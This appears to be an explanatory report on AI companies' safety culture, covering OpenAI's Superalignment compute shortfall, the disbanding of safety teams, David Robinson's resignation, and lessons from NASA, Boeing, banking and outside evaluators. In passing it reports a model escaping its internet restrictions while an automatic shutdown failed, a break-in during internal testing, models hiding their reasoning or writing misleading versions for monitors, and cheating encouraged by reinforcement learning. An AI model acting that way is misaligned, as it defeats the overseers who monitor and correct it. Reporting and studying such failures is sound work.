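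### The computing power that Superalignment didn't get

In July 2023, OpenAI set up Superalignment, a separate team with a powerful leader, to find ways to control future AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime alignment researcher. According to Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, the team was also meant to be a check on the researchers building OpenAI's models. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over four years.

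In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to that share. OpenAI reset its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between resets. Leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

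One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023, a promise of 20% in each of the four years would have given the team 2,000 chips throughout, while 5% a year would have given it 500. The promise could even have meant 1% in each of the first three years and 17% in the fourth, which would have let executives refuse nearly every early request and still say they were keeping it. In that case, the team, which lasted less than a year, would have ended before most of its chips were due.

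Sutskever's support helped the team a great deal while it lasted. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to fire Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power then got worse, because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over it. Another said the problems had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true, since even a co-founder might have had to argue for chips.

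The team published research that December on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

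This is strong evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, or at least kept it in a way the people doing the work couldn't recognise. It is weaker evidence that safety researchers had more trouble getting chips than capability researchers did, because chips were scarce and nobody has published how often the same executives refused other teams' requests. Still, like other long-range research, Superalignment couldn't promise to improve the next product.

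### Why OpenAI spread the work out

Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that they wanted a different approach, with "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn explains that this meant putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. The company moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research group. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the case for no longer keeping them separate from other researchers, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

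OpenAI's argument, like Mark Chen's argument for merging safety with research in 2026, is reasonable for faults in current models. It is less convincing for problems that no current model has, because a training team has no immediate use for findings about them.

OpenAI's later spending on monitoring fits that distinction. The company accepts the extra computing costs because it won't run much of its reinforcement learning without monitoring. So safety work can get plenty of computing power once training depends on it, but training didn't depend on the work of a separate research team.

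In October 2024 OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for human-level AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced this as he resigned. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. The staff moved to other teams. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage on policy, left soon afterwards and told colleagues that, with the team gone, she could pursue safe AI more effectively from outside.

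The Mission Alignment team, which explained and promoted the company's mission to staff and the public, reportedly ended in February 2026. It had seven members, according to Tech Brew (2026), which cites the newsletter Platformer. Its head, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. The team didn't test models, so closing it probably had little direct effect on launches.

OpenAI closed three safety or mission teams in less than two years, and no launch depended on any of them. It reassigned most of the staff instead of dismissing them, and outsiders can't see how much of their old work they continued. But a researcher who joins a training team gets a new manager and new deadlines, and no team leader has to account for delays in her old project.

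Other companies appear to mix the arrangements. In 2024 Google DeepMind had one safety organisation that included long-range researchers and a team that did safety training for the then-current Gemini models, which is close to the central arrangement. Anthropic has specialist groups for alignment science and for safeguards, and it tests models during training. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. xAI has published too little for outsiders to tell where it fits.

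### What staff told researchers

Interview studies of "responsible AI" staff, who mostly worked on fairness, privacy and similar issues, found many of the same problems before the current race began. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at companies that built or used AI for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. The practitioners commonly described employers that acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press, and reward systems that gave little credit for responsible AI work.

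For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed about two dozen people who worked to bring ethics into technology companies' products. The interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and to quantify ethical problems for managers who rewarded what they could measure. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. Raising problems was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

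The finding about reorganisations suggests that safety staff can lose useful contacts when a company moves them closer to products, a loss the company may overlook. Over time, Ines learns which engineer will tell her about a late change to a model and which executive reads her memos. If a reorganisation halves her chance of learning about a problem, it also halves her chance of changing a decision, even if her new job has the same authority.

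Product staff aren't free to speak up either. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked in software. Many lacked the power to resolve their concerns, and insecure jobs and company incentives limited what they could do. This gives some reason to doubt that only safety staff suffer when they object, although neither group in these studies consisted of people testing frontier models for catastrophic risks. The interviewees were also volunteers, and people with frustrating jobs may be more willing to talk. The studies show how the pressure works, but they can't show how common it is at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026.

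### Robinson's complaint

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led safety transparency work, written much of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which was mostly about how people at the company work. He wrote that new rules and laws would not be enough.

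Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, finds out what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. He accepted that this had served the company well with chatbots. But in an interview carried in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that agents that act in the world need far more rigour and redundancy than was needed even a few months earlier.

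Robinson argued that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. If each of 12 launches has a 5% chance of a serious failure, there is a 46% chance of at least one. A company can accept those odds if it can withdraw a faulty chatbot within days, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but not if a failure might be irreversible. Robinson cited a warning from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, that rapid gains in ability could soon lead to a catastrophic loss of control. If so, Robinson wrote, "the time for trial and error is over".

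His examples included the Hugging Face break-in and the model that got around its internet restrictions in September. In the second case, the monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down automatically as it should have, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. He also mentioned Anthropic, which had admitted that a wrong setting had switched off some of its safeguards. He called such failures "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate", as quoted in the Financial Express article *‘Not nearly careful enough’*.

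Robinson called his colleagues smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, according to Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. But in his view, people who have succeeded through "extreme confidence" expect to solve problems as they arise, and they rush from one launch to the next without taking enough care.

He wanted AI companies to learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where one person's mistake rarely causes a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also thought that, before building much more capable systems, companies needed new science to ensure that models would behave safely when nobody was watching. According to thezvi, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that nobody knows how to do this, so it wasn't a matter of money or effort.

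OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training, as Mint reports. Its point about holding models back was fair, since it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra only days before Robinson's essay appeared. But that decision doesn't address the complaint about how people work between launches.

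Robinson is a strong witness because he helped write the rules he considers insufficient, and someone in his position would be more likely to overrate them. He isn't a programmer, as Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out, so he can better describe how OpenAI prepared its launches than judge whether a particular safeguard would have worked. Achiam, who had worked with him at OpenAI, called the core of his criticism "substantial and correct".

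The September escape also suggests that rules and habits are hard to separate. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed, which supports Robinson's view that having a safeguard on paper isn't enough. A rule requiring staff to test the shutdown before every training run might have caught the fault, but only if staff in a hurry did the test properly, so the rule would still depend partly on the culture.

### Is trial and error the problem?

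OpenAI's defence of iterative deployment starts from its view of how AI will develop. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to picture human-level AI arriving in a single, sudden moment, but now sees it as one point in a longer series. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, people can learn from mistakes with weaker systems before building stronger ones.

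An episode in 2026 supports part of this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff gave a few colleagues access to a model trained for long tasks, and the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. Laboratory tests might never have revealed some of those faults. But staff found them through limited internal use, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI had to release the model to customers to find them.

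Brundage similarly says that companies should learn from experience when there is no other way to learn, but that releasing a model with faults they already know about only speeds up the launch. He regrets having helped to spread the phrase "iterative deployment" because he thinks it gave people a licence to be sloppy. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon disagreed, calling the approach a massive success and saying that if AI is now too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this through iterative deployment. thezvi quotes the exchange.

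Ines could apply Brundage's distinction before a launch by writing down what the company expects to learn from an immediate release that it couldn't learn from three more weeks of testing. If the only answer is that customers want the model, the reason to launch is commercial, and calling the launch a safety experiment hides that.

Pressure through shares or missed deadlines affects people differently, but everyone in a company, including both safety and product staff, can pick up the habit of moving fast. Robinson described the atmosphere at OpenAI to Klein as frantic and full of adrenaline, with different functions coming together almost like a ballet. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports him saying that the company kept publishing warnings but also kept training and deploying the models it warned about. A safety report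 has to be ready on launch day like everything else, and the people who write it can work as hard as anyone to meet the date without feeling that someone is pressuring them.

A former OpenAI safety employee thought he should perhaps have stayed and fought for a different culture, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Although he was senior, he apparently didn't have time to change how the company worked.

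### What executives hear

Some staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic think their leaders have lost touch with how serious the risks are. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) heard this from several employees of leading AI companies, who also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

They had technical reasons to worry. Besides the cheating that reinforcement learning can encourage, sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the companies could fix these problems, but others wanted them to stop training new models.

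AI executives seem to understand the danger in general. Altman publicly called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for a slower pace. But they may still not know what testers found last week. Suppose worrying results pass through three managers, and each leaves out a fifth of the results they receive to keep the summary short. Only 51% would reach the top. The leadership can end up with a much calmer picture than the staff even if nobody hides anything.

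A separate safety team with its own route to the chief executive would lose fewer results in this way. Staff inside product teams would probably lose more, because the managers above them also want to launch. OpenAI's reorganisations may have led to more of these losses, although Mills found similar worries at Anthropic, which hasn't closed a series of safety teams. The report also doesn't separate safety staff from capability staff. If both groups are equally worried, the gap is mainly between executives and everyone else.

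Some employees have suggested keeping the strongest models inside the companies. The companies would lose sales but could still use the models to build products and do research. This would remove much of the pressure of launch dates, but not the pressure to train models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during internal testing.

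### Does a shared mission help?

A culture of concern about AI may help protect a company's staff against commercial pressure. Anthropic works hard to build such a culture, and thezvi finds that its technical staff show a much greater sense of understanding and responsibility than people at other AI companies. A tester there can probably expect colleagues to take her seriously. In the earlier formula, that raises her chance of changing a decision and reduces any harm to her career.

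But he also sees much of Anthropic relying on the belief that it will muddle through because it is better run than its competitors. Staff who joined to make AI safe can easily conclude that the world is safer if their company stays ahead. The mission then becomes a reason to launch, one they may find harder to resist than money because it appeals to their conscience.

Suppose Ines thinks that a six-week delay would cut the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.5%. She also thinks that if less careful rivals take the lead, the chance of an equally bad accident elsewhere will rise. She should support the delay if she puts that increase at 0.2 percentage points, but oppose it if she puts it at 0.8. Her tests can help her make the first estimate but are almost no help with the second. She will probably get the second from her colleagues, most of whom chose the company because they thought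 it was more careful than the others.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) described executives and researchers who increasingly felt that they couldn't safely slow down on their own and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint. They may be right. This belief can lead staff to campaign for a coordinated slowdown, as many have, but it can also lead them to put up with the next launch while they wait for one.

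Anthropic's actions that summer fit either view of its culture. It declined to pause training but raised its published risk estimate. A company with good safeguards and honest staff might do both, and so might a company that was candid about the risks in general but too confident about its own work.

Testers can guard against bias more easily when their mission gives them a narrow duty. "Find out whether this model can help amateurs make a biological weapon" leaves less room for thoughts about competitors than "make sure that AI goes well". A company can ask testers to write down their answer to the narrow question before anyone discusses competitors, and leave executives to argue about the broader one. The testers would still work among people who want the company to succeed, and after a few years they would probably share many of their colleagues' assumptions. Brundage said he left OpenAI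 partly because he found it difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day.

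## What do other industries show about employees who check their own employer?

Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from aviation and nuclear power. Older industries have long employed people to check their employer's work, but some of those people faced much the same pressure as Ines. The most detailed evidence comes from spaceflight, aviation and banking, where disasters led outsiders to examine how the checkers worked and who paid them.

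### Spaceflight: safety staff paid by the programme they checked

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam.

NASA has no shareholders, but it depends on Congress and the White House for money. In 2001 the International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, so NASA staked its credibility on launching a section called Node 2 on February 19, 2004. After delays in 2002, meeting that date required ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Staff cut some testing at the launch site and ran more tasks in parallel to make up lost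 days.

Senior managers told the board there was no undue pressure to meet the date. The workforce disagreed, and the board found the evidence supported the workforce. One worker suspected that the schedule affected decisions subconsciously, even when people didn't want it to. An AI executive who sincerely denies putting pressure on testers could be wrong in the same way.

In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last launch, another shuttle's tank lost foam from the same place that Columbia's tank later would. NASA had classed the earlier losses it noticed as in-flight anomalies. This time a programme board chose a less serious label and told the tank's engineers to find the cause, but their deadline slipped until after Columbia's launch. The investigators describe the schedule as part of the background to the choice of label, though they don't show that it was the reason.

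NASA's safety staff could have objected at the key meetings during Columbia's flight, but they were largely silent. The shuttle programme paid for much of their work, and its budget determined how much safety support it could "buy" from each NASA centre. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the programmes were sustaining the livelihoods of the experts who oversaw them. One division chief advised the shuttle's managers on safety and also ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was reviewing his own work. Safety careers had also lost prestige.

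Other engineers did speak up. A team assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove the damage was dangerous without the pictures they needed. Their 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the top managers' meeting. Ines would be in the same position if executives refused her three more weeks of testing and then asked her to prove the model was dangerous.

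Testers can face pressure through their budget even if nobody threatens them. Suppose Paul's launch team pays for all of Ines's testing, and a harsh finding adds a 10% chance that he will halve next year's order. Her team's expected loss is 5% of its budget. If ten product teams each paid a tenth, the expected loss from annoying one would be 0.5%, and if headquarters paid for everything, it would be zero. Even a tester who doesn't care about her own pay might worry about losing colleagues and future tests.

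### The independent authority, and what NASA did with it

The board proposed an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could waive a requirement. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and control the shuttle's safety staff.

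The authority would still be part of NASA. At a press conference transcribed by SpaceRef, a board member explained that it had to be separate from the programme that had a schedule to meet, but not from the agency as a whole. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," another member, Stephen Turcotte, said in remarks quoted by Warwick.

The board based its proposal partly on organisations with better records. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. It keeps decisions about technical requirements separate from management of cost and schedule, and its director serves for at least eight years, so a manager under schedule pressure can't simply wait for a new one. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches it had verified,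 compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

These comparisons are suggestive, but the board chose organisations that had already succeeded, and it did not look for independent checkers who had failed. The rocket figures came from a briefing at one of the Aerospace Corporation's own forums, and the commercial rockets may have been newer or less proven, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to independence.

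NASA adopted much of the proposal in 2005. Its chief engineer gave named experts authority over particular systems and technical fields, and programme managers neither supervised nor funded them. Within a year, a new administrator began moving this authority into NASA's existing engineering departments, where some of the people who held it also worked on the projects. Programme managers still couldn't change the safety requirements themselves. NASA later settled on separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* says this arrangement carries out the board's recommendation, although it separates the people with authority from the projects less clearly than the 2005 version did.

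Schedule pressure soon returned. *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* describes how, three years after the accident, NASA delivered a redesigned fuel tank to the launch site before it had finished testing whether the tank was safe to fly. Managers insisted they were willing to delay the launch.

A more recent case shows that formal authority does not guarantee that people will speak up. In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the space station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, and several of its thrusters failed on the way. According to Aerospace America, investigators found that NASA's desire to have two companies that could carry crews sometimes overrode technical concerns. Staff described shouting in meetings and managers who dismissed unwelcome views. "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed," one told the investigators, as quoted in Spaceflight Now's *Independent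 report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026).

NASA had also let the programme that oversaw Starliner investigate itself at first. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, called this inconsistent with the agency's safety culture, according to Wattles (2026), in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*. But during the mission, NASA very cautiously refused to bring the astronauts home in Starliner, although this embarrassed Boeing and extended a trip of about eight to ten days to 286. The people who worried about safety therefore won the most important argument, despite having lost some before the launch.

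In another reorganization in May 2026, NASA announced that its associate administrator would also serve as chief engineer and that the directorates that run missions would report directly to the administrator (NASA, 2026). This keeps the chief engineer out of the missions' chain of command, as the Columbia board would probably have wanted, but it adds the role to an already large job.

NASA's safety staff had no equity in the shuttle programme. The pressures that mattered most there were a fixed deadline and a budget that the programme controlled, and paying AI testers in cash instead of equity would not remove either.

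### Aviation: Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. Boeing's authorized representatives verify for the FAA that designs meet the agency's requirements, while Boeing pays and promotes them. They have more formal authority than AI testers, because an aircraft can't go into service without the certification they work on.

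Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS activated in normal conditions and pushed the nose down when it shouldn't have. According to a letter from DeFazio and Larsen, the two Democrats who led the House of Representatives' investigation, Boeing officials had told the FAA at least twice that pilots' manuals didn't need to mention MCAS because it operated only far outside normal flight.

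The House committee found several cases in which Boeing's representatives had not given the FAA important information. In some of them, as an extract quoted by AirInsight shows, a representative had raised concerns inside Boeing, which wanted to sell the aircraft, but not with the FAA.

DeFazio and Larsen also cite an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, when the company was still getting the MAX certified. Of the respondents, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had these figures almost two years before the first crash. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure only in June 2019 and March 2020.

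The survey is strong evidence that many staff felt under pressure, but it doesn't show whether they felt more pressure than other Boeing engineers, or whether anyone approved a bad design as a result. It also suggests that a company shouldn't rely on having several checkers. If each of three checkers has a 29% chance of staying silent and they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports a problem is about 2%, but it could be close to 29% if all three fear the same manager.

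Production staff felt the pressure too. A supervisor on the MAX's final assembly line warned senior managers about schedule pressure and safety in June 2018, four months before the first crash. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a chapter on production pressure, with a section on a countdown clock. The committee's Democratic majority prepared the report, but the survey figures came from Boeing.

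Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer picks for this work, and at large manufacturers it must assign its own staff to advise these representatives. Supervisors who interfere with their work can be fined. The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in 2024 that Boeing had made interference harder but that managers could still retaliate through salary and furlough decisions.

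A similar law for AI could give Ines a named official to call and make it illegal for Paul's manager to pressure her. California's SB 53 protects her only after she makes the right kind of report to the right person. But an AI regulator would need enough technical staff to understand her report, and the FAA delegated so much work to Boeing partly because it was short of such staff.

### Banking: does a risk officer's rank matter?

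NASA and Boeing are single organisations, but there are enough banks to compare statistically. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied whether large American bank holding companies, which own banks and related businesses, lost less money when they had powerful risk managers.

They scored each company with an index of six measures. Four concern the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for limiting losses: whether the company has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee has at least one independent director with banking experience and whether it meets more often than average. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, weights the six measures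 to produce a single number that captures as much of the variation between companies as possible.

Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which is the average fall in a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

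Even a small effect on tail risk could save shareholders a lot of money. To use invented figures, if a stronger risk officer cut the average loss on those days from 5% to 4.5%, shareholders in a $50 billion bank would lose $250 million less each day. But this measures only harm to shareholders, and a risk officer who protects them well may be much worse at protecting the public.

A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer's rank may have made no difference. Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with this partly by using earlier scores to predict later losses, so the losses couldn't have caused the scores. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent differences in caution between banks. But a bank that became more cautious in a particular year could still have promoted its risk officer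 and cut its risks for that reason. Banks might also strengthen risk management when they plan to take more risk, which would make it look less effective than it is.

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, followed 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that regulators worried about. The sociologists suggest that risk officers promoted these products because they saw their job as increasing shareholder value, and that other managers policed themselves less once somebody else was in charge of risk.

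The second explanation could easily apply to AI companies. Suppose Paul's team would catch half of a model's serious faults, and Ines would catch 40% of the rest. Together they would catch 70%. But if Paul's team relaxes because Ines is there and catches only 10%, and Ines still catches 40% of the rest, together they catch 46%, which is less than Paul's team would have caught alone.

Both studies may be right. Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how powerful the risk officer was, while Pernell and colleagues looked at what happened after a bank appointed one. A bank can also hold more derivatives without losing more money. Together, the studies suggest that a safety team with little power may do some harm if its existence reassures everyone else.

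### Which protections have good evidence behind them?

The evidence for giving safety staff a separate budget comes mainly from several reviews of NASA. After the Challenger shuttle disaster in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office. In 1990, government auditors found that safety offices at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. In 1999, another team found that safety staff weren't independent enough. NASA had still not centralised the funding when the shuttle Columbia was lost. This is good evidence that depending on a programme for money weakens oversight, but NASA was also cutting staff and communicating badly, so nobody can say how much a separate budget alone would have helped.

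Some statistical evidence supports a reporting line that avoids the people who want the launch. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profits in the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive. This may be because better-run banks were more likely to choose that arrangement. The result still favours giving Ines a route to OpenAI's board committee, rather than only to the executive in charge of research.

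Ellul and Yerramilli provide the best evidence that rank matters, although Pernell and colleagues give a reason to treat it with caution. Anthropic's choice of a co-founder, Jared Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer looks better in terms of rank than in terms of financial independence.

The evidence on how to pay checkers is weakest for employees. The best experiment involved outside pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Ellul and Yerramilli counted high pay as a sign of strong risk management, and much of a top bank executive's pay comes in shares, so their results don't support paying risk staff only in cash. The results don't show that shares help either, because high pay may only reflect rank.

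Bank regulators acted without waiting for better evidence. In 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, said that the pay of risk and control staff should be independent of the business areas they oversee. Since 2014 the US Federal Reserve has required the largest banks' risk officers to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and has required their pay to be consistent with judging risks objectively. Neither rule bans paying these staff in shares, but both would rule out paying Ines a bonus for helping Paul launch on time.

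### How AI companies differ

Boeing's representatives check aircraft against rules that Boeing cannot rewrite. AI companies have few agreed standards of that kind, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed the thresholds they set for themselves. An independent technical authority at either company would first have to write the requirements it would enforce. It would need to write them when no launch was imminent, because otherwise everyone would know which model each proposed requirement would delay.

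AI companies also have fewer serious accidents to learn from. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. But Ines can't learn anything about biological weapons from one of its examples of AI harm, a voice assistant that told a child to touch a coin to a live plug. Without a record of similar failures, she has to rely more on her own judgement, and pressure can sway that more easily than it can change a known failure rate.

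But a record doesn't help people who misread it. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA knew of four occasions when foam had come off the same part of the tank without causing a disaster, and managers took this as reassurance. If each foam loss had carried a 20% chance of destroying the shuttle, NASA would still have had a 41% chance of avoiding disaster all four times. An AI company that has released several models without a catastrophe has similarly weak evidence that the next one is safe, particularly if it is more capable.

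AI companies release new versions much faster than older industries do. The FAA took about five years to certify the 737 MAX, while an Anthropic model may be the company's newest on sale for about two months. A long independent review could take up most of that time. Staff also have to make safety judgements many times a year, which gives a company in a hurry more chances to wear them down.

Frequent releases can also make a delay easier to accept. Before the space station, NASA could swap the order of shuttle flights if one fell behind. Station flights had to go up in a fixed sequence, so one delay pushed back the next, and staff told the Columbia board that this created a new kind of pressure. AI companies can usually change the order of their releases, as NASA once could with its flights. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol in the same week that it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies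 lose this flexibility when a specific model has to be ready for a fixed date, such as a stock market listing. Testers would then most need a budget and a boss that don't depend on the launch.

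## Do outside evaluators escape the pressure?

Suppose Ines leaves the company, gives up her shares and joins a nonprofit that tests other organisations' models. Her new manager has no launch date to meet. E in the earlier formula falls to zero, so she loses no share value if her result ends a product line. Paul's manager can't slow her promotion, and her new colleagues' bonuses don't depend on her result.

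Evaluators at an outside nonprofit still need an AI company's permission to test a model before release, and the company decides how many days they get. They also have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Their employer may depend on fees from the companies it assesses, and evaluators who used to work for one of those companies may hope to return.

Funding is the source of pressure that outside evaluators can do most about. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations made by their employees or at their direction. METR's *Updates* put the commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026 at about $71 million. The companies do give METR large amounts of free computing, measured in tokens. Buying 10 billion tokens of output from Fable 5.2 at the list price would cost $400,000, well under 1% of those commitments. But METR can't use donations to buy access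 to a model that isn't on sale.

Apollo Research, which will assess OpenAI's models, generally asks for a fair market fee. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the outcome, as well as unrelated grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not help evaluate it. These rules deal well with shares and bribes, but a company that dislikes a report can still hire another evaluator next time.

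Evaluators have fewer defences against the pressure that comes from wanting a later job at an AI company. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries that compete with those at the top AI companies, so its staff have less reason to move for the salary alone. But a nonprofit has no shares to offer, and a tester who plans to apply to Anthropic next year may be reluctant to embarrass it.

Confidentiality can also isolate an evaluator from her colleagues. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels and withholds the most restricted information from most of its own staff. An evaluator with access to it might then have nobody to ask whether she has misread a result.

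### The wish to be invited back

An outside evaluator who cares only about safety still has a reason to keep the company happy. Suppose Ines is such an evaluator, and blunt wording would raise the chance that her report changes a decision from 20% to 30% but lower the chance that the company invites her back by 20 percentage points. If the company does invite her back, she expects to carry out five more assessments, each with a 20% chance of changing a decision. Bluntness would gain her an expected 0.1 changed decisions now and lose her 0.2 later, so she tones the report down. If she expected only two more assessments, the later loss would be 0.08, and she should be blunt.

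Similar pressure affected the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research said they did not want to deter AI companies from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this shaped their judgements in drafting, editing and redacting their report. They changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They also said they stood by their findings and, apart from confidential details, had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Few evaluators admit to this kind of pressure, and readers can't tell how different the report would have been without it.

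Companies have sometimes also had formal control over what evaluators publish. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, a condition METR had not accepted for any other report on its website.

Even so, METR has published criticism of companies it evaluates. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that deals with automated AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size, questions and framing of a survey that Anthropic relied on. Anthropic invited METR back. It may want the criticism, or it may have judged that dropping a well-known critic would look worse.

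### What changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

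Researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 in the comparison group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke. In the repeat measurements, 59% did, so at least 52 of every 93 factories that passed were over the limit. The false readings clustered just below the limit.

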